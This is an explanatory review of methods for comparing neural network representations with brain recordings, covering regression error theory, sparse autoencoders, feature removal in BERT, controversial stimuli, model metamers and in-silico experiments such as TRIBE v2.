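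Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, derived a formula that shows why dimensionality alone cannot settle the matter. For ridge regression with p training images, the expected prediction error, as a share of the response's total variance, is

error(p) = Σᵢ Wᵢ × [κ² / (1 − γ)] × 1 / (pλᵢ + κ)²

Wᵢ is the share of the brain response's variance that lies along the network's i-th component, so it measures alignment. The numbers κ and γ are the same for every component and depend on the penalty, p and the λs:

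κ = α + κ Σᵢ λᵢ / (pλᵢ + κ)

γ = Σᵢ pλᵢ² / (pλᵢ + κ)²

where α is the ridge penalty. Suppose a network has two components, with λ₁ = 0.1 and λ₂ = 0.001, p is 100, and the penalty is such that κ = 1. The regression then misses less than 1% of the response variance along the first component but 83% along the second. If 10% of the brain's response lies along the weak component, the total error is 9%. If half of it does, the error is 42%, although the network's effective dimensionality is the same in both cases.

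The formula predicted real errors closely for 516 layers of 32 networks (R² = 0.97 for V4 and IT), so Canatar and colleagues could use it to estimate the error from one network's variances combined with another's alignment. A trained ResNet-50 predicted IT better than an untrained one because of its alignment. Giving the untrained network the trained network's variances made no appreciable difference. Effective dimensionality also did not correlate well with error across their networks, but they mixed architectures and kept position information, the two choices that Elmoznino and Bonner warn against. The ResNet-50 result is stronger evidence because it holds the architecture constant. Richness may well help explain differences among trained ResNets, but it is a poor explanation of why training improves prediction.

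Networks with equal errors can also differ in how the error is spread across components. An error of 10% might come from a single component that the regression misses or from ten that contribute 1% each. In V2, V4 and IT, standard ResNet-50s and versions trained to resist tiny misleading image changes had nearly the same error, but the resistant networks' error was concentrated in fewer components. Rankings may also depend on the number of images. With few images, regression learns almost nothing about weak components, so a larger dataset could favour a different network.

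### Several features in one unit

A network can represent more features than it has units by letting each unit take part in several, which is called superposition. This works if the features rarely occur together, as with cats and cars. Two networks might have the same features but distribute them differently across their units. If a unit in one network responds to a single feature and the matching unit in the other responds equally to that feature and two unrelated ones, their correlation is only 1/√3, or about 0.58.

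In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) tried to undo the packing with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero for any given image. In toy networks with 64 known features packed into 16 or 32 units, using sparse autoencoders raised the one-to-one match between two networks that differed only in their starting weights.

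They then used the sparse features to predict responses in high-level visual cortex from NSD. In one participant, the encoding score rose by 13.9% for a ResNet-50 and by 3.5% for a vision transformer, and three others showed similar patterns. The autoencoders had learned only from network activations.

This is consistent with the invariance of regression to linear mixing, because a sparse autoencoder is nonlinear. It sets small values to zero, which lets it separate features that no weighted sum of the original units could separate. It computes everything from the existing activations, so it adds no information about the photograph, and the gain comes from making existing information easier for a linear mapping to use. The ResNet gained more than the transformer, so the re-expression also changed the gap between their scores, even though the contents of both networks had stayed the same.

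Longon and colleagues concede that the autoencoder may be constructing new features instead of recovering ones the network already had. Its nonlinear step can improve a linear prediction whether it constructs features or recovers them, and we have no list of a real network's true features to check against.

### Networks trained only on brain scans

Networks trained on different signals can also earn equal scores. In *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, Khosla and Wehbe (2026) trained networks from random starting weights to predict NSD responses in four regions selective for faces, bodies, written words and places, without labels, captions or any other task. Their baseline was a network of similar depth trained to name objects in ImageNet.

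On new photographs, the brain-trained networks reached about 65% of the noise ceiling, and their scores did not differ significantly from the baseline's in any region at the 1% level. The word region came close, with a p-value of 0.014.

The networks' internal features were less alike. Khosla and Wehbe compared the units that stood for individual voxels with a large dictionary of labelled objects, parts, colours and textures. The units matched only a few concepts, such as heads in the face region's network and signboards in the word region's, while object-recognition networks are known to develop detectors for a wide variety of things. An encoding model can ignore the detectors it doesn't need, so having them doesn't lower the baseline's score.

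The networks did differ in how much data they needed to predict the brain responses of new people. Khosla and Wehbe kept each network fixed and fitted only the final weights to the responses of four new people. With 100 photographs, the brain-trained networks for faces, bodies and places reached more than 78% of their eventual score, compared with 60% to 67% for the ImageNet network. The brain-trained networks evidently have fewer irrelevant features, which makes the right weights easier to find.

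Even a match with "heads" may not mean that a brain region responds to heads as a category. When Khosla and Wehbe removed all photographs of a region's preferred category from the training set, the networks still mostly became selective for that category. They conclude that these regions respond to general visual patterns that are especially common in faces or words.

### When measures rank networks differently

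Fitting weights on a network's features to brain data can change its apparent similarity to the brain more than training does. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* (2021) reports that trained networks accounted for 57% more of the explainable variance in human high-level visual cortex than untrained ones, and that fitting improved the match by a further 124%. The networks had many of the right features but in the wrong proportions. Fitted weights can correct this but RSA without fitting cannot, so the two methods can give different results for the same network.

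Similarity measures also give conflicting results outside vision. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) compared recurrent networks with two sets of neural recordings from monkeys. Which network came closest to the recordings depended on the measure, and so did whether the networks came closer than baselines made by modifying the recordings. What counts as a good score also varied with the measure and the dataset.

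No measure is best in every case. *No Universal Winner in Model Selection* (2025) finds that regression suits responses that are linear combinations of a model's features. RSA may be better suited to responses that depend on the similarities among stimuli. Using two measures also doesn't always provide two independent tests. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* explains that RSA and CKA are closely related, though researchers often treat them as separate.

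*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) proposes choosing the mapping between networks and brains by testing which mappings work between animals. The mapping should be flexible enough to match responses from the same brain area in two animals, but strict enough to match different areas less well.

*Only Brains Align with Brains* applies a related standard to 47 networks and fMRI recordings of ten people watching three-second videos. For most visual regions, several networks tied with the best one, in that their average scores fell within its 95% confidence interval. These included CLIP, the video network V-JEPA 2 and a network trained to recover the three-dimensional layout of scenes. With regression, the best networks predicted almost every region at least as well as other people's brains did, which left hardly any room to separate these networks, although RSA left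 more.

To break the ties, the study used each region's relation to all the others. Activity in one person's V4, for instance, matches another person's V4 to some degree, V1 to another degree, and so on through the visual areas. This gives a profile:

profile = [match with V1, match with V2, …, match with the last region]

A layer that truly resembles V4 should have the same profile as V4, so the researchers correlated the two. The brain profiles were very stable from person to person, but even top-ranked networks often failed to reproduce them, and networks that had tied on a single region differed sharply on this test. A layer that matches V4 because it contains a bit of everything would presumably match many other regions too well, so its profile would differ from V4's. The profile doesn't identify which features cause the difference.

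### Is prediction a good test of a model?

*Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) argues that good predictions can come from networks that have little in common with biological vision, and that deep networks explain almost none of the findings of a century of research on human perception.

Their main complaint is that benchmarks average results over images that differ in many ways at once, whereas a controlled experiment changes one property of the images and checks whether the response changes. Brain-Score, for example, includes IT recordings in which the size, position and angle of objects varied systematically, but it gives each network a single score for all of them. It does the same with a behavioural experiment that compared photographs with line drawings to test the role of shape. If one network scored 0.6 on photographs and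 0.2 on drawings, and another scored 0.4 on both, their averages would be identical and would hide the difference between photographs and drawings that the experiment was designed to measure.

Bowers and colleagues extend the objection to carefully matched networks. Even if two networks differ only in their training images, comparing their benchmark scores does not show which visual properties caused the scores to differ.

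Several of the published replies accept much of the diagnosis. Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, agree that current networks fail many psychological tests, including tests of global shape and of how people group parts of an image. But networks used to rely on texture far more than people do, and some newer ones rely on shape about as much as people do. Wichmann and colleagues conclude that "today's limitations are often tomorrow's success stories". Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, are less hopeful that progress alone will fix the problems, arguing that networks' strategies differ more from people's as the networks become larger and more accurate.

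Others defend the models as a framework for generating and testing hypotheses. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) value deep networks because one system can address many phenomena, whereas traditional psychological models tend to cover one each. A network that takes any image as input makes a prediction for any possible experiment, including ones that could prove it wrong. Summerfield and Thompson (2023), in *Thinking beyond the ventral stream*, would keep deep learning but use stimuli and tasks that resemble what vision evolved for, such as understanding scenes and preparing skilled actions.

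In their response, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* (2023), Bowers and colleagues agree that deep networks will play an important part in modelling human vision. The remaining dispute is over what such models are for and how to evaluate them. Networks could still become good models despite today's failures, but that possibility does not make a benchmark average more informative. Whether networks are good models of human vision matters little to someone who studies the networks themselves, but the objection to averages matters just as much to them, because a score pooled over all the images cannot show which image properties the network and the brain both respond to.

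## Which experiments can tell which feature drives the prediction?

To find out which feature drives a prediction, researchers have to change something and see whether the prediction changes. They can remove a property from a network's activations, or find stimuli for which rival explanations predict different brain responses. Removal needs no new recordings, but it also removes anything correlated with the property. New stimuli can separate properties that usually occur together, but researchers must record brain responses to them. Neither approach shows that the network uses the feature.

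### Removing one property

Suppose a researcher suspects that BERT predicts brain activity partly because its embeddings carry the tense of the sentence. The test has four steps.

1. Label every word of a story with the tense of its sentence.
2. Fit a regression that predicts each of BERT's 768 activations from the label.
3. Subtract the predicted activations from the real ones.
4. Refit the encoding model on what is left and compare its score with the original.

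The third step is

R = W − tθ

where W is the table of activations with one row per word, t is the list of labels, θ holds one fitted weight per activation, and R is the remainder. Traces of tense may survive in R in some nonlinear form, but the encoding model is linear too and cannot use them.

In *Joint processing of linguistic properties in brains and language models*, Oota, Gupta and Toneva (2022) applied this to fMRI recordings of 18 people listening to one story. They removed six linguistic properties, one at a time, and used linear probes to check that each was gone. The table shows averages over BERT's 12 layers. Its last column shows how closely the drop in probe accuracy tracked the drop in brain score across layers.

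| Property removed | Probe accuracy before | Probe accuracy after | Correlation with loss of brain score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 72% | 45% | 0.22 |
| Depth of the grammatical tree | 77% | 42% | 0.44 |
| Sequence of main phrases | 79% | 46% | 0.45 |
| Tense | 88% | 46% | 0.25 |
| Singular or plural subject | 94% | 52% | 0.25 |
| Singular or plural object | 94% | 50% | 0.26 |

Removing any of the six properties significantly lowered the brain score in every layer, while removing random labels did not. Oota and colleagues conclude that the two syntactic properties, tree depth and phrase sequence, do most to explain why BERT's middle layers predict the brain best. The support for this conclusion is limited, because it rests on correlations of about 0.45, which account for only a fifth of the variation between layers. Removing all six properties still left much of the brain score,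 so BERT and the brain must share other information.

The main weakness of removing a feature is that this also removes part of any feature correlated with it. Imagine a voxel that responds only to sentence length, in a story where length and tree depth correlate at 0.6. Removing tree depth from the activations also removes the part of length that correlates with it. The highest correlation an encoding model can reach with the voxel then falls from 1 to √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8, even though the voxel does not respond to tree depth.

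Oota and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and their probes show one clear case. Removing object number cut the accuracy for subject number from about 94% to 71%. For the other properties, removing one mostly left the others intact, but the probes could only test labelled properties. The random control was also rather easy to pass because its labels varied from word to word, while most of the real labels stay the same for a whole sentence, as slow drifts in the blood signal roughly do. Random labels that changed only between sentences would have been a fairer comparison.

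### Starting from the network's own features

A researcher has to name a property before removing it. With a sparse autoencoder, the researcher can instead use regression to select from thousands of features, then work out what the selected ones respond to.

*Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026) used autoencoder features to predict the fMRI responses of eight people listening to 200 sentences. The autoencoder had about 32,000 features for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. For each voxel, one regression selected a few features and a second fitted their weights. On average, 18 features predicted a voxel's response about as well as the layer's 2,304 ordinary activations.

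Lepori and colleagues also added each sentence's surprisal to the regression, a measure of how improbable its words are under the language model. In voxels that respond most to sentences that are hard to process, surprisal alone predicted responses as well as surprisal and sparse features together. In voxels that respond more to abstract content or more to concrete content, adding the sparse features improved the predictions. One feature, active for descriptions of places and scenes, was associated with weaker responses in 156 of 160 voxels that respond more to abstract sentences.

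Looking up what a feature responds to can also reveal a dull explanation for its predictive success. Two of the features the regressions selected most often were active mainly on the first token of a sentence, so their average over the sentence tracked the number of tokens. Every sentence had the same number of words, so a high token count meant some words were rare enough to be split into pieces. An ordinary encoding model would have used the same information without anyone noticing.

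The autoencoder's features ran from general ones that roughly approximate the layer to increasingly specialised ones. The regressions relied heavily on the first 128, or 0.4% of the total. This resembles the finding that a few widely shared dimensions account for much of the match between vision networks and visual cortex. Lepori and colleagues caution that this reliance could also reflect the coarseness of voxels, since averaging over hundreds of thousands of neurons may erase the finer features.

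*Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) combined sparse features with feature removal. GPT-4 sorted the features of GPT-2 XL into types such as semantic and syntactic, and two people checked a sample of its labels. In eight people who had listened to 27 stories, the semantic features alone had an encoding score of 0.285, 94% of the 0.304 for all features together. Random features with the same total variance scored 0.213.

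But when Guo and colleagues removed the semantic features and refitted the regression, the score was still 0.194, or 64% of the original. The two groups of features overlap in what they predict, so 94% of the prediction cannot be attributed only to the semantic features. By variance partitioning, only 52% of the explained variance belonged to the semantic features alone. The labels are also imperfect, since human annotators rejected 11% of the features that GPT-4 had called semantic.

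Evidence from vision is mixed. Longon and colleagues found that sparse features raised encoding scores, but *Prototypes of the Mind* reports that sparse features of DINOv3 predicted fMRI less well than a set of learned visual prototypes did. The sparse features with the highest weights for a brain region also had less in common with one another. *BrainExplore* (2025) trains the autoencoder on brain responses instead of network activations. An encoding model predicted about 120,000 of these responses and only about 10,000 were measured, so the autoencoder's features may partly describe the encoding model.

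### Describing a voxel in a sentence

Sparse features still need labels. Two methods skip that step and turn a voxel's encoding weights directly into a caption.

*BrainSCUBA* (Luo, Tarr and colleagues, 2023) predicted each NSD voxel's response from CLIP's image embedding, scaled to a length of 1. The predicted response to an embedding e is w·e + b, where w holds the voxel's weights and b is a constant. This is highest when e points in the same direction as w, so the ideal embedding is w divided by its length. No real photograph has exactly that embedding, so Luo and colleagues averaged the embeddings of two million photographs, giving by far the most weight to those closest to the ideal, and passed the result to a network that writes captions.

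The nouns in the captions matched the known preferences of face, body, place and food areas. New pictures generated from the captions also got high predicted responses from a second encoding model, built on a different network. This is weak evidence that the captions are right, because that model also used a CLIP-type network and was fitted to the same brain data, so it could share the first model's mistakes.

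In *LaVCa*, Matsuyama, Nishimoto and Takagi (2025) tested their voxel captions against measured responses. To caption a voxel, they found the photographs with the highest predicted responses among 1.7 million and used one model to describe them. GPT-4o then extracted the common keywords, and another program joined these into a sentence. They predicted the voxel's response to each held-out NSD photograph from the similarity between the voxel's caption and the photograph's caption. These predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.26 with the measured responses over the 5,000 best-predicted voxels in each of four people. BrainSCUBA's captions reached 0.23, and captions shuffled among voxels scored close to zero.

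So a single sentence captures real information about a voxel's responses. But the held-out pictures were also NSD photographs, in which the same things tend to occur together. A voxel that responds only to horizon lines would probably get a caption about beaches, and that caption would pass the test.

### Pictures on which the models disagree

A picture of a beach with the horizon hidden would expose that mistake, and researchers can search for such pictures automatically. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, designed images to make two models disagree. Suppose model A should see a 7 in an image and model B a 3. The image's score is

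score = min[ P_A(7), 1 − P_A(3), P_B(3), 1 − P_B(7) ]

where P_A(7) is the probability that model A assigns to a 7 being present. If A gives 0.9 to the 7 and 0.1 to the 3, while B gives 0.8 to the 3 and 0.2 to the 7, the score is 0.8. Because the formula takes the smallest of the four terms, one hesitant model is enough to lower the score. The search starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise the score. Whatever people then see in the image, at least one of the models must be wrong.

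Golan and colleagues applied this to nine models that read handwritten digits. They chose 20 images for each of the 36 pairs of models, added 100 ordinary digits, and asked 30 people to rate how likely each digit was to be present in each of the 820 images. When both models in a pair were ordinary classifiers, the images mostly looked meaningless to people, even though one model might confidently detect a 7 and the other a 3, which counts against both models. A model that learns what images of each digit look like, instead of only learning to tell the digits apart, predicted people's ratings best. In a second experiment, with small photographs of objects, the best predictor was a model that learns both what images of each kind of object look like and how to tell the kinds apart. No model fully explained people's ratings in either experiment.

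The models classify ordinary digits correctly almost every time, so they rarely disagree, and an experiment with those digits can hardly tell them apart. Networks may tie on NSD for a similar reason. To use the method on encoding models, a researcher would look for pictures where the models predict very different responses in the same voxel, then show those pictures to someone in a scanner.

### Stimuli made to drive a response

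A researcher can also search for a stimulus that should produce an extreme response according to a single encoding model. Because the model can be differentiated, the researcher can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the predicted response, adjust the pixels, and repeat. Bashivan and colleagues (2019) made images this way to drive neurons in monkey V4, and Tuckute and colleagues (2024) used a language model to find sentences that would drive or suppress the human language network. Both groups then measured the real responses, which largely went in the predicted direction. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* cites both studies as evidence that a model that predicts a system well can also be used to control it.

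Synthesizing images to drive a neuron is a harder test than predicting its responses to more photographs, because the search for images can go beyond the stimuli used to fit the model. An encoding model that relied on a coincidence in the photographs would tend to produce images that barely activate the neuron. But success doesn't identify the feature, because a synthetic image may contain a curve, a texture and a contrast edge, and the neuron may respond to only one of them. Success also doesn't show that the model is accurate in general. Ren and Bashivan found that networks can be much worse at predicting V4 responses to synthetic patterns than to pictures of objects.

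Many newer methods do not test their predictions with new brain recordings. *NeuroVolve* (2025) evolves images towards a chosen pattern of responses in a particular person's brain. It uses one encoding model to guide the search and another, based on a different network, for validation. As with BrainSCUBA, agreement between two models fitted to the same recordings is no substitute for showing the person the images and recording the responses.

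### Images that look the same to a network

Two stimuli are metamers for a system if they are physically different but produce the same response in it. To make a model metamer, a researcher records a layer's activations for a photograph, say of a dog, and then adjusts a noise image until it produces nearly the same activations:

find x′ that minimises ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖²

where x is the photograph, x′ the new image and h(x) the layer's activations. If people also see a dog in x′, the layer and human vision ignore some of the same differences. If they see only noise, the layer responds to patterns that are enough for the network to recognise a dog but mean nothing to people. It must also be blind to differences that people notice at once.

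Feather and colleagues (2023) made metamers from a range of networks and found that people often could not recognise them. An encoding score can easily miss this mismatch, because sets of natural photographs almost never include noise that a network classifies as a dog. The encoding model's weights can also ignore features that the brain lacks, whereas a metamer has to match the network's response across the whole layer. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* adds that if a network ignores the same differences between images as other networks do, people are more likely to ignore them too. This agrees with the finding that the dimensions most networks share are the most brain-like.

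People's judgements depend on the whole visual system, so their failure to recognise a metamer doesn't show which brain area distinguishes it from the photograph. *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models* (2026) applies the method to encoding models fitted to human visual cortex. It looks for image changes that leave the brain responses predicted by one family of models the same, then checks whether the predictions of other families also stay the same. Where two families predict different responses to a change, a brain scan could show which prediction is right.

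### Simulated experiments

Scanning is expensive, so it would help to try an experiment on a model first. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) presents TRIBE v2, a model developed at Meta that predicts activity across the whole brain from video, sound and text. It combines the activations of three pretrained networks and was trained on about 450 hours of fMRI recordings of 25 people.

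D'Ascoli and colleagues gave TRIBE v2 the stimuli from classic experiments and compared its predictions with the results from real participants. The model correctly identified the areas that respond most to faces, places, bodies and written words. It also correctly predicted that areas that process speech respond more to speech than to other sounds, and that sentences activate the left hemisphere more strongly relative to the right than lists of words do. Pictures flashed for one second are quite unlike the films and stories it was trained on, so the model did generalise. But these effects are among the largest and best known in the field.

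In an outside test, *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?* (Nasirzadeh Orang and While, 2026) gave TRIBE v2 less familiar material: the charts from an earlier study in which 20 people viewed the same kind of data as flat bubble charts or as three-dimensional surfaces. That study reported 14 clusters of cortex that responded more to one type of chart than the other. TRIBE v2 correctly predicted which type for 11 of them, mostly in visual areas. Guessing would do that well about 3% of the time if the clusters were independent, but neighbouring brain areas are not. The people were also answering questions about the charts, while TRIBE v2 received only the images. D'Ascoli and colleagues list the lack of any active task as a basic limitation.

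Researchers can vary one property at a time in a simulation as often as they like, which makes it an inexpensive way to choose pictures for a real scan. The simulation is less informative about the networks that supply its features, because TRIBE v2's flexible, nonlinear mapping was trained on a great deal of brain data and may itself compute a distinction that those networks represented only weakly.

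### How well one brain predicts another

All these tests leave open how good a match should be. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* proposes that a model should be as similar to a brain as one brain is to another, in behaviour as well as in internal activity. A researcher picks a measure of difference and computes two sets of values:

brain set = differences between every pair of brains

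model set = differences between the model and each brain

The model passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two sets and the model's values are not systematically larger. By this standard, the best models have reached about 90% of the similarity between individuals on common benchmarks for monkey IT cortex and human visual cortex. They are further behind on hearing, language and the prediction of physical events.

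The proposal requires a correction for noise, because without one a model can seem to predict a person's brain responses better than another person's brain does. Suppose two people's brains respond identically, but each recording correlates at 0.6 with the true response. The two recordings will then correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, while a perfect model, which has no measurement noise, will correlate with each recording at 0.6. TRIBE v2's predictions matched the average response of a large group about twice as well as the typical member's recording did, and part of that advantage comes from the noise in a single person's scan.

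Small samples make the test lenient. Many monkey studies use two or three animals. Three animals give three pairs, and a rank test that compares three values with three others can't produce a two-sided p-value below 0.1, so the result depends entirely on the comparison of averages. The proposal recommends collecting more data and testing each model with several measures and stimulus sets. Even with plenty of data, passing the test shows only that a model is about as close as another brain would be by the chosen measure. The test doesn't identify which features they share, so it complements feature removal and new stimuli but doesn't replace them.

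### Present in the network or used by it?

Oota and colleagues removed tense from a copy of BERT's activations before passing it to the regression, leaving BERT itself unchanged. The experiment can therefore show that tense, or something correlated with it, helps predict brain responses, but not that BERT uses tense to predict missing words. The same limit applies to sparse features that a regression selects and to captions written from encoding weights.

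To test whether a network uses a feature, a researcher has to change the feature inside the running network and see whether the output changes. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis*, did this with three models that process video, sound and text together. They identified sparse features that helped predict brain responses to a television series, then set them to zero. The brain predictions got worse in all three models, and by more than when they zeroed other, equally active features. But question-answering accuracy fell in only one model, Qwen3-Omni, by 9.6 percentage points on the OmniBench test.

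In the other two models, zeroing the features that matched the brain apparently did not make the answers less accurate. Those models may never have used the features for such questions, or other features may have taken over. Zeroing cannot distinguish between these explanations. It may also put a network into a state that no real input produces, so even a clear drop in accuracy could come from that unusual state rather than from losing the feature's information. Guo and colleagues point to a better test, which replaces a feature's value with its value for a second input that differs in one respect, then checks whether the output changes to match. This requires matched pairs of stimuli, which the natural stories in most brain datasets don't contain.
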